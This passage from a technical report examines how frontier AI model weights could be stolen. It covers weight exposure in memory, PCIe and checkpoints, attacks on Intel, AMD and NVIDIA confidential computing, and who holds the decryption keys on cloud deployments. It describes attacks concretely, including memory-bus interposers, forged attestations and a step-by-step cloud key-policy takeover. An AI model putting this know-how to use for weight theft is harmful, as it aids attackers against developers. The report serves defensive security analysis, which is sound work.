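Next, the weights pass through transfer buffers in host memory and cross PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPUs. A conventional server encrypts neither the buffers nor the PCIe traffic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack called Hermes, which reconstructs a neural network exactly from a recording of PCIe traffic. Hermes requires a recording device inside the server, so the most likely attacker is a technician or someone else with physical access.

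The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs the model, which may be weeks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that a conventional server's administrators can read this memory through PCIe. Jain and colleagues also describe TunnelS, an attack that uses a modified driver and idle PCIe capacity to copy GPU memory without interrupting the model.

While a model runs, the links between GPUs mostly carry intermediate results. They carry weights if one GPU receives the file and passes parts of it to the others, or if the operator moves part of the model to a different GPU. An attacker with another GPU on the same network might be able to intercept the weights.

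When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file called a crash dump, including the data key and any decrypted weights. Many companies automatically collect these files in a system that a lot of engineers can read. Debuggers can read the memory of a running program, and profilers, which measure performance, can reveal what it is doing. The developer should turn off crash dumps for the loading program and keep debuggers and profilers off production servers.

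### The same load in confidential-computing mode

In confidential-computing mode, the loading program runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM) and receives the data key only after attestation. This shuts the host's administrators out of most of the places where they could otherwise read the key or the weights:

| Place | Who can read it on a conventional server | Who can still read it in confidential mode | What reduces the remaining risk |
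|---|---|---|---|
| KMS client (data key) | Administrators, the hypervisor, anyone with a suitable kernel flaw | Software inside the VM | Erasing the key after loading |
| Host memory | The same attackers | Software inside the VM | Decrypting in small chunks and overwriting them |
| File cache | The same attackers, and other users if permissions allow | Software inside the VM | Decrypting in the loading program |
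| Transfer buffers and PCIe | Administrators, anyone with a probe | Nobody without the session keys | Hiding the size and timing of transfers |
| GPU memory | Administrators, anyone with a suitable driver-level attack | Software inside the VM, or someone who opens the chip package | Auditing the software and guarding the hardware |
| Links between GPUs | Other GPUs on the network, anyone with a probe | On eight-GPU Hopper systems, anyone with a probe; on Blackwell, nobody without the keys | Using Blackwell or later |
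| Crash dumps and profilers | Anyone who can read the dumps or run the tools | Anyone who receives dumps made inside the VM | Disabling dumps and rejecting developer modes |

The main remaining risk is the software inside the VM. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design does not protect against. If a malicious request exploited a flaw in that code to take over the program, the attacker could read the weights from inside the VM. Some attacks also break the TEE itself.

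A hardware firewall on the GPU blocks access from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a test of this firewall that read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's control registers from the host. The share that returned a nonzero value was 7.94 percent with confidential mode off and 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 positions do, so outsiders cannot rule out that some are useful to an attacker.

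The researchers also found that the host could still see some details of the commands sent to the GPU, and could estimate the size of a transfer from how long it took. These leaks reveal some of what the machine is doing, but not the weights. A malicious host might also be able to repeat or reorder commands, because the GPU does not protect the markers that track each command's place in the queue.

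Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's profiler switched off its GPU tracing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so a key policy should reject it like any other debug mode.

### Whether accelerator memory is itself encrypted

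Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but Jain and colleagues write that confidential mode controls who can read that memory and does not encrypt it.

NVIDIA wrote in a 2023 white paper that the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, "is not encrypted". The processor also works on unencrypted data. NVIDIA considered the HBM safe from common physical attack tools.

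The later white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which covers both Hopper and Blackwell, is less direct. It describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, with data decrypted once it reaches protected memory. One sentence mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the 2023 paper contains almost the same sentence, and the HBM it describes was definitely unencrypted. HBM on Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 is therefore almost certainly shielded from access but not encrypted. Asad and Grunseid did not test the memory's security, but they found that confidential mode did not slow it down, as one would expect without encryption.

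The RTX PRO 6000 is an exception among Blackwell products because it encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The card's memory is in separate chips outside the GPU package, where a probe could reach the connections more easily.

The lack of encryption in HBM matters only if an attacker can get past the firewall or into the package. Restarting the GPU does not help the attacker, because the GPU blocks access to its memory until the memory has been wiped. Opening the package to probe the HBM would probably destroy the chip, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. That risk should deter a technician or burglar, but a state could buy GPUs of the same model and practice on them.

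### Losing a key or losing one machine's memory

A stolen data key exposes every copy of the weights encrypted with it, including backups and files stolen months earlier. The thief still needs an encrypted copy, but can take it from wherever protection is weakest.

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets only what that server holds. In the example, that is half the model, or 1 TB. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it out would take:

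1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 125,000,000 bytes per second = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

That gives the developer time to notice. But a version compressed to 0.6 TB would fit on one server, so the attacker could take the whole model from there.

A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by encrypting each server's share of the file under a different data key. If two servers each load half of the model, for example, neither receives the key to the other's half. This adds no requests to the KMS, since each server still fetches one key.

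Erasing keys promptly also helps. Suppose 1,000 servers each load the model once a day and need the key for three minutes. The key is then in memory for 50 server-hours a day, compared with 24,000 if the servers never erase it. This is a good reason to decrypt in the loading program rather than in the file system, which has to keep the key for as long as the files are unlocked.

### Exposure during training

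Training exposes the weights on more machines and in more places. The accelerators read and update the weights at every step, so the weights must stay readable throughout the run. Many large runs also divide the weights among accelerators, which fetch the missing parts from one another before computing each layer. The links between accelerators carry the whole model at every step, and an attacker who taps enough of those links could collect it.

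Confidential computing covers only some of these connections. Jain and colleagues note that it does not encrypt the networks that join separate racks. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters in confidential mode on eight B200s in a single server. They note that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data bound for another server must go through the CPU instead, where software can encrypt it. They did not measure training across several servers, although the largest runs use thousands of accelerators.

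Every new checkpoint also starts out unencrypted. The accelerators copy their data to host memory so that training can continue while the server saves the copy. If 1,000 accelerators divide a 14 TB checkpoint equally, a server with eight of them holds 112 GB, less than 1 percent of the total. An intruder would have to break into many servers to collect a whole checkpoint from host memory.

A checkpoint would be easier to steal if it were encrypted only in storage, because the readable files might first pass through the file cache, a local drive and the storage service's own machines. The training program should therefore encrypt its share of the checkpoint in host memory before writing it anywhere. The remaining readable copy is then in host memory, and the program can overwrite it after each save.

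The developer can also restrict what the training program may decrypt. The program saves checkpoints throughout the day but needs to read one only after a failure. The key policy could therefore let it create new data keys but not unwrap old ones. A separate recovery account could have permission to open the latest checkpoint. An intruder on the training servers could still copy the current weights, but not the whole archive.

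Jain and colleagues consider training less exposed than inference because the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Close management helps, but constant change offers little protection late in a run, when the weights are nearly final.

### Research that needs to read the weights

Some researchers need direct access to the weights, for example to study how a model works internally or to compress it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left interpretability research and fine-tuning out of their design.

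A TEE can hide the weights from the cloud operator during this work, but not from the researcher. It is impractical for the developer to approve each new version of a program when a researcher may rewrite an experiment many times a day. If the developer approves an interactive coding tool instead, it in effect approves any code the researcher types. A dishonest researcher, or an intruder who has taken over the researcher's account, could then read the weights.

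One solution is to run experiments on a protected server and limit how much data can leave it. Many experiments need only *activations*, the intermediate results the model computes. These can reveal weights too. A typical layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

If *W* has *n* columns, someone who knows *n* independent inputs and their outputs can solve for every weight. But those outputs contain as many numbers as the matrix, so a limit on outgoing data slows this method as much as it slows copying the weights directly. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes up 537 MB in 16-bit format. Leaking it at RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would take eight weeks, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of matrices.

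A limit this strict would also block many legitimate experiments. Researchers can do some of their early work on smaller models or on models with public weights, where a leak would matter much less.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose making a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to reassemble. AI software normally stores each part of a model in one continuous region, which makes the layers easy to find. CloakLM breaks this up in three ways:

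- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across memory in pages of 2 MB, and can move them again while the model is running.
- It fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down an attacker who is copying memory.

CloakLM's design assumes that the server's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers are trustworthy, and that the attacker works from outside them, for example from another machine, from another GPU on the same network, or by probing the hardware. It therefore does not protect against a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, which is one of the main threats that confidential computing addresses.

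Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. It reduced the share of the model's address ranges that corresponded to continuous physical memory from over 90 percent to less than 3 percent. They then tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory, assuming that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check against. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB with it. They also simulated the Hermes attack on a small image classifier, where CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

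The overhead was low. Rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the models then ran at normal speed if CloakLM rearranged it only occasionally. The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. In return, it increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

Scattering is much weaker than encryption, because every weight is still readable and only the order of the pages is secret. The 64 MB in the test fills 32 pages, which have 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible orders. That is far too many to try one by one, but an attacker doesn't have to, because the pages contain clues to where they belong. A partly correct AES key gives no such clues, because the decrypted data would still look random.

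An attacker who already has a similar model, such as an earlier checkpoint, could match the pages by their contents. A 2 TB model has about a million pages, so comparing each with every page of the known model takes about a trillion comparisons. If each comparison used 1,000 weights, they would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. Uncertainty about where each page begins would add work, but probably not enough to stop a well-equipped attacker.

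GPUs also keep *page tables*, which record where each page is, and usually store them in the same memory as the weights. A complete copy of GPU memory might therefore include the page tables needed to reassemble the model. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have these tables.

CloakLM's stated aim is to raise the cost of theft, and its stated criterion for success is that rebuilding a model costs more than training one. An eight-hour test of one method is far from enough to show that. CloakLM could still be a low-overhead addition to confidential computing, since HBM is unencrypted in both cases, but a developer should not use it as a substitute.

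### Measuring the exposure that remains

The tests described here cover individual servers, so they provide little evidence of how many readable copies and keys a large cluster contains. A developer could find out by loading a dummy model filled with a recognizable pattern, using a test data key, and then searching for the pattern and the key. The search should include host memory, file caches, drives, crash dumps and network traffic, and testers should repeat it with the access of a host administrator, a neighboring customer and a researcher.

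For each place, the testers should record how much of the model they could read, for how long, and how many people and programs had the necessary access. They should do this during normal operation, a restart after a crash, and a checkpoint save, because a server may leave readable data behind when it fails even if it doesn't in normal operation. Searching again after the program has supposedly erased the data would show whether it did.

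The developer would also need to know what share of the machines holding real weights run in confidential mode, including machines used for training and research.

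## Whether confidential-computing hardware withstands attack

Running every machine in confidential mode protects the weights only if nobody can fake an attestation. Each processor signs its attestations with a private key, and the key service relies on that signature to tell a protected server from an ordinary computer. In 2025, researchers stole Intel signing keys with home-made equipment costing less than $1,000. In 2026, other researchers used only software to extract the secret behind some of AMD's signing keys.

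### What a thief can do with a signing key

A thief who has a chip's signing key can forge an attestation on any computer, using the measurement of the approved program and the thief's own public key. The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, so the service encrypts the data key for the thief even though the HSM is working as intended.

The thief also needs the wrapped data key, a copy of the encrypted weights, and an account that can reach the key service. An intruder with a stolen login may already have all three, and attestation was supposed to stop that kind of intruder.

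If the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right model, the signing key doesn't have to come from one of the developer's own machines. A thief can buy a server, attack it in private and use its key against a developer on another continent, and guards at the developer's data center cannot prevent this.

### Why encrypted memory is exposed on the bus

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects single programs. All three encrypt the server's main memory. The encrypted data travels between the processor and the memory modules over wires called the memory bus. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and its slot to watch or alter that traffic.

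*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the 2025 attacks mainly to *deterministic* encryption, in which the encrypted bytes depend only on the key, the memory address and the data. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted bytes appear both times, so an observer can tell that the data was repeated without decrypting it.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel signing key from a single signature by recognizing values in their encrypted form. For example, suppose a program repeatedly picks one of 16 known values from a table, using a different 4 bits of a 256-bit secret key each time. An observer who has learned what each value looks like when encrypted can tell which one the program picked, and therefore which 4 bits it used. After 64 choices, the observer knows the whole key.

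The encryption also lacks *freshness*, meaning the processor cannot check whether it is reading the latest data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write, the old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly.

Encrypted weight files avoid both problems by using nonces, tags and a trusted record of the current version. These take up almost no space in a large file, but they would add much more overhead in memory, which processors read in units of about 64 bytes. Adding a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag to each unit would increase memory use by 44 percent, and the processor would still need a protected record of the latest nonces. Shorter values would reduce the overhead but not remove it.

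Intel's SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A large model could not run in 512 MB.

### Four attacks through the memory slot

Researchers have published four interposer attacks since the autumn of 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

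| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | GPU attestation | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | $50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to corrupt or replay it | No effect reported | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | No effect reported | Outside the threat model |
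| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Passed with another computer's attestation | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no mitigation planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One short visit and control of the host software | $159 | Forged TDX attestations; a TDX VM's memory in the default mode | No effect reported | Both companies had advance notice |

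Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects memory requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, the device gets around the software updates Intel and AMD released to fix BadRAM, the researchers' earlier attack.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used WireTap, a passive attack, to extract the key that Intel SGX relies on for attestation (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

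The same group then extended the method to newer machines in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to an account in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

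The researchers extracted the keys from a small Intel program on each machine that both TDX and SGX attestations depend on. The machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a key service that required current firmware would still have accepted them.

Chuang and colleagues did not extract AMD's attestation key, so AMD's design held up better than Intel's in one respect. Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation keys are exposed to an interposer because they pass through main memory. Chuang's team did, however, extract signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where a newer feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone watching the bus. A similar attack might recover the temporary private key that a loading program uses to receive the data key.

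The DDRop attack uses a memory interposer to drop selected writes to memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack to alter the memory of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it. The interposer runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory bus, a change that an alert operator might have noticed.

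In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, leaving its attestation unchanged. A key service that rejects debug mode would therefore not detect the attack. A stronger optional mode of TDX blocks this attack but not the one that matters most for key release, in which the researchers started their own VM and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed the false measurement, so the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key.

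### Attacks that need only software

Several 2026 attacks on AMD processors don't require an interposer, which an intruder would have to enter the building to install. The attacker instead controls the host's software, a threat SEV-SNP is meant to withstand.

Fabricked interferes with how an AMD processor routes memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack works every time, gives a malicious host full access to a protected VM's memory and lets the host forge attestations. In September, *Mior* (2026) reached similar results by corrupting the routing differently, so that the chip's security processor wrote its settings to a device the attacker controlled. *SKYFALL* recovers data from confidential VMs using traces left in the processor's cache.

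Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, targeted the secret from which AMD derives its signing keys. Each chip has a root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to get a different key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the version 5 key is the seed hashed 250 times, and the version 6 key is the seed hashed 249 times. Someone who steals the version 5 key would have to reverse a hash to get the version 6 key, which is infeasible. AMD designed the scheme this way so that a break of old firmware would not compromise new firmware.

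But anyone with the root seed can calculate the keys for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They loaded old, vulnerable firmware through the server's baseboard management controller and exploited missing protection around the chip's permanent settings. They could then forge an attestation for any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

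Software flaws are usually easier to repair than physical ones. Intel (2026) released an update when it disclosed flaws in its TDX firmware in August. A developer can install such an update and set the key policy to reject older versions. Developers can also prevent some leaks without new firmware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says programs can avoid one cache-based attack if their memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

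Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a real fix for their attack requires new chips. Some physical attacks can be fixed in software, though, as BadRAM was. An update to a Milan processor, however, cannot make a stolen root seed secret again.

### What the attacks mean for NVIDIA's GPUs

Outside tests of NVIDIA's confidential mode have found minor leaks but no way to read the weights from GPU memory. The interposer attacks don't reach that memory either, because on NVIDIA's data center GPUs it sits in the same package as the processor.

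TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged an attestation for the CPU and presented it with a genuine one from a GPU in a different computer, as if that GPU were in their own machine. They tested this on two applications, including an interface for a language model, and both ran without any TEE protection. This works because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, so a forged CPU attestation undermines both.

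An attacker who can read the memory of the CPU's confidential VM doesn't need this technique, because NVIDIA's reference design decrypts the weights in that memory first.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD say their products do not promise protection against these attacks. In response to TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and Intel said its earlier position had not changed. Manufacturers designed the server versions for data centers, where the operator is responsible for locks and guards.

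Most intruders work remotely, and most dishonest administrators can log in to the servers but can't physically reach them. Confidential computing makes it much harder for both groups to steal the weights. A developer who rejected it because of interposer attacks, which require physical access, would give up that protection for no benefit.

Critics answer that customers buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, who owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list as threats technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that use the law to compel access. An attacker can install an interposer in minutes and do the rest through software. The equipment costs less than the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur, but the attack requires much more skill than an amateur is likely to have. The DDRop group has published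 its designs, and this will reduce the skill needed.

For weights that a state might want, the critics have the better case. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks makes sense for a developer who guards its own servers and releases keys only to them, but much less sense for one who rents servers and releases keys to any genuine chip. The software attacks on AMD also weaken the manufacturers' defense, because they required no physical access and so the exclusion doesn't cover them.

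### Revoking chips, listing machines and guarding the site

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a compromised chip, after which key services should reject its attestations. But someone has to discover first that the chip's key was stolen, and a thief who extracted it from a privately owned server has no reason to reveal that. Revocation also doesn't disable any data key the thief has already received. For Milan, where an attacker might have extracted the seed from any chip, the cautious choice is to stop releasing keys to the whole generation.

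A stronger measure is to release keys only to machines on an approved list, because attestations normally prove what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could divert a supposedly verified connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

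Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, uses the permanent identifier that each processor has:

1. When a server arrives, its owner checks the manufacturer's evidence and reads the identifier from it.
2. The owner signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. When the server later asks for a key, the key service verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that its identifier matches one of the owner's certificates.
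4. If a server is sold or compromised, the owner revokes its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

A signing key stolen from another machine no longer works, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different identifier. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, so checking 1,000 servers would take roughly five seconds of processor time. A developer should probably also list its GPUs and record which CPU each belongs to, so that another computer's attestation is harder to use.

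Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. AMD lets cloud providers use a signing key that identifies the provider. According to Shen and Qin, however, AMD delivers this key protected by the chip's own key, so a stolen Milan seed might expose it too. Another project, Proof of Cloud, keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations, which several organizations check and vote on.

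None of these schemes helps if an attacker steals a signing key from a listed machine. That could happen before delivery, so Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant platform data when the server is installed. After that, the list's reliability depends on the physical security of the building. Staff should inspect memory slots on arrival and after every repair, and nobody should work on an open server alone. A developer who rents servers has to rely on the cloud operator to do all this and to provide an honest list, which brings back much of the trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. Thiergart and colleagues would instead move the keys into tamper-protected accelerators.

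### A test that would settle the matter

The published attacks mostly target one component at a time. A more useful test would target the complete system that protects a model, with current CPUs and GPUs, the latest firmware, the developer's own loading program and key policy, and dummy weights. An independent team would try to obtain the data key, copy a recognizable part of the weights, or get the key service to release the key to an unlisted machine.

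The team should make two attempts. In one, it would control all the host's software but have no physical access to the server. In the other, it would also get an hour alone with the server, after unlimited practice on identical hardware. RAND's security levels suggest a budget of $1 million for a test at SL3 and $10 million at SL4.

If the team succeeded remotely, the manufacturers' defense would fail even for the attackers they do promise to stop. If it succeeded only with physical access, developers could keep using the technology but would have to treat the building and the list of machines as part of the encryption system. If both attempts failed, that would be good evidence that the hardware withstands attackers with the budget tested, but not that it would withstand a state with a thousand people and years to prepare.

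On current evidence, the physical attempt would probably succeed against the CPU. Much less is known about the GPU, because none of these attacks included an attempt to extract its built-in signing key or probe the memory inside its package. The test should include both. If the GPU's key proved easy to steal, even designs that remove the CPU from the trusted part of the system would need new chips.

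## Who holds the keys when others run the model

A developer that rents servers relies on the cloud operator to guard them. Many developers give up more control by licensing a model to a cloud company that runs it, or by installing it on a customer's own machines. In these arrangements, the organization that controls the key service is the *custodian* of the weights. The custodian decides which machines get the data key, so courts and governments can pressure it.

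### Four possible custodians

The custodian could be the developer, the cloud provider, a serving partner (a company that runs other companies' models, often on rented servers) or the customer that uses the model. On conventional servers, without a TEE, the choice has these consequences:

| Custodian | Who can read the weights | Who can stop the service | Whom a court could order to hand over the weights |
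|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on rented servers | The developer and the cloud provider | The cloud provider at once; the developer by withholding the key at the next restart | Either company |
| Cloud provider, which runs the model itself | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, without involving the developer |
| Serving partner, on rented servers | The partner and the owner of its servers | Either of them | Either of them |
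| Customer, on its own servers | The customer | The customer | The customer, under the law of its own country |

The developer normally keeps a copy of the model too, so a court could also order the developer to hand that over.

If a TEE works as intended, the owner of the servers can no longer read the weights. The custodian still can, by approving a different program and releasing the key to it. The owner can also still stop the service. Cohere, for example, acknowledges that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart its encrypted service, though the operator cannot read the prompts.

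A court can order a cloud provider to hand over only what it controls, which is just the encrypted files if the provider has no key. If the provider also runs the key service, it can hand over the model itself, and the order may forbid it to tell the developer. Storing the files abroad may not help, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that American providers control in other countries.

Governments can also order a company to stop supplying a model, and encryption does not protect against that. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Microsoft meanwhile went ahead with the general release of Claude on its own cloud, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos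 & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places where a developer could run the KMS if another company hosts the model.

**The developer's account at the hosting cloud.** This is the most convenient choice, since the cloud's own KMS may already be able to check attestations from the cloud's TEEs. But anyone who takes over an administrator's account can change the rules. For the 2 TB model, the attack on AWS that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of would go like this:

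1. An attacker steals the login of an administrator of the developer's AWS account.
2. The attacker searches the account's storage, finds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, and looks up which wrapping key protects them.
3. The attacker edits the policy of that wrapping key. The old policy allowed decryption only by an attested program. The new one also allows it for an account the attacker controls.
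4. The attacker sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks the edited policy and returns the data key.
5. The attacker downloads the encrypted file and decrypts it on another computer. At 10 gigabits per second, the download takes 27 minutes.

The attacker didn't have to break the HSM or the TEE, because one edit removed the requirement for attestation.

The cloud provider could get the same result without stealing a login because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, it has physical and network access to its own KMS and could bypass the policies. Some providers reduce this risk by restricting what their staff can do. AWS designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access and promises this in its service terms. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. Even where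 staff cannot log in to a server, they may have administrative tools that can duplicate it or change its security settings.

**The keys can be held on a separate machine that belongs to the developer**, either in the developer's own building or at a different cloud company. The attack then fails at step 3, because the AWS administrator has no control over the key policy. The benefit is that the attacker now has to break into two separate systems. Someone at the developer still has to be able to edit the policy, and an attacker could go after that person, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this placement eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy.

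In exchange, the developer takes on work that the cloud provider would otherwise do. It has to secure a connection to the KMS over an outside network, protect the keys, and check attestations. A mistake in checking attestations could let an imitation TEE obtain the data key. The servers also can't load the model while the connection is down.

The key service can run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), alongside the program that loads the model, and create a key that never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as calling for this placement. If the developer builds the key release policy into the measured program, an administrator cannot edit the policy without changing the measurement.

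Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart would erase a wrapping key kept there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping a TEE running permanently and storing the key in its encrypted memory, which adds engineering work. A developer would need several such machines, because if there were only one, its failure would destroy the key. The wrapping key would also depend on the same hardware as the weights, so an attack that exposed the TEE's memory could reveal a key that protects other copies. If the wrapping key were in a separate HSM, the same attack would expose only the data keys the HSM had released.

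For a developer that rents its servers, the separate machine is probably the best of the three options today, provided the wrapping key is in an HSM there. It removes the hosting company from the decision to release the key. A small developer without experienced security engineers might be safer with the cloud's KMS, because a badly built key service could be easier to break into than a well-protected cloud account.

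### Customer-managed, imported and external keys

Cloud companies sell several kinds of key that give customers more control. When a developer rents servers, the developer is the cloud's customer.

- A **customer-managed key** is one that the developer creates in the provider's KMS. The developer sets its policy and decides when to rotate or delete it, but the key stays in the provider's HSMs.
- An **imported key** is one that the developer generates elsewhere and uploads in encrypted form. The developer can keep its own backup and delete the cloud's copy, but until then the provider's HSMs hold the key.
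- An **external key** stays in a device outside the cloud. The provider's KMS has to ask that device each time it needs the key, and the developer can refuse.

None of these keys stops the provider from reading data in use, because in every case a server in the provider's building ends up with a readable data key and then with readable weights.

The keys differ in how well they protect stored files. With a customer-managed or imported key, the developer relies on the provider to enforce the policy. With an external key, the provider could not decrypt a stored file on its own, even under a court order, unless it already had the data key from an earlier request.

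To prevent the provider from reading the weights while the model runs, the developer also needs a TEE and a key service that releases the data key only after attestation. An external key store does not provide this automatically, because the unencrypted data key usually passes through the provider's KMS on its way to the server. The developer's key service would instead have to encrypt the data key for the TEE, so that the provider could relay it without being able to read it.

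### How major models run on other companies' clouds

Anthropic's models are available through several clouds, and the company that operates them varies. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS runs the infrastructure and Anthropic's staff have no access to it. AWS sets up a separate deployment account for each model supplier, and the supplier cannot enter that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

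AWS also uses attestation within this service. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that components handling weights produce signed measurements through NitroTPM, a security module in AWS's own server design. AWS promises that no operator, whether from AWS, the customer or the model supplier, can access customers' data, but this promise is about prompts. A developer that wanted the same assurance for its weights would be relying on AWS's hardware to check AWS's software.

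Businesses can also buy Claude through AWS while Anthropic runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service in which AWS handles logins and billing, and the model may run outside AWS.

Microsoft's Foundry service offers a third arrangement. Claude can run either on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with Anthropic operating the inference, or on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft gives the same account of the Azure version. By contrast, Microsoft itself operates the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, InfoQ (2026) reported.

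| Service | Whose infrastructure | Who operates the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Managed by Anthropic, possibly outside AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, Azure version | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, Anthropic version | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Anthropic does not disclose in these documents who holds the keys to the weights. The company that runs inference doesn't necessarily hold them. For example, AWS could run servers that request each key from a service Anthropic controls, or Anthropic could run a model on Azure with keys in Microsoft's KMS.

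OpenAI is no more specific in its security policy for OpenAI for Countries, its program of AI partnerships with other governments. It promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval, and mentions hardware-backed security and "strong cryptographic safeguards", but doesn't say who would hold the keys in a partner country's data center. Cohere says its encrypted service creates keys inside the TEE, but those keys protect prompts, and Cohere doesn't say who holds the keys to the weights either.

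Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their key systems secret, but disclosing who holds the keys would tell an attacker little. It would also help outsiders judge how many companies could lose a model or be forced to hand it over.

### NVIDIA's division of roles

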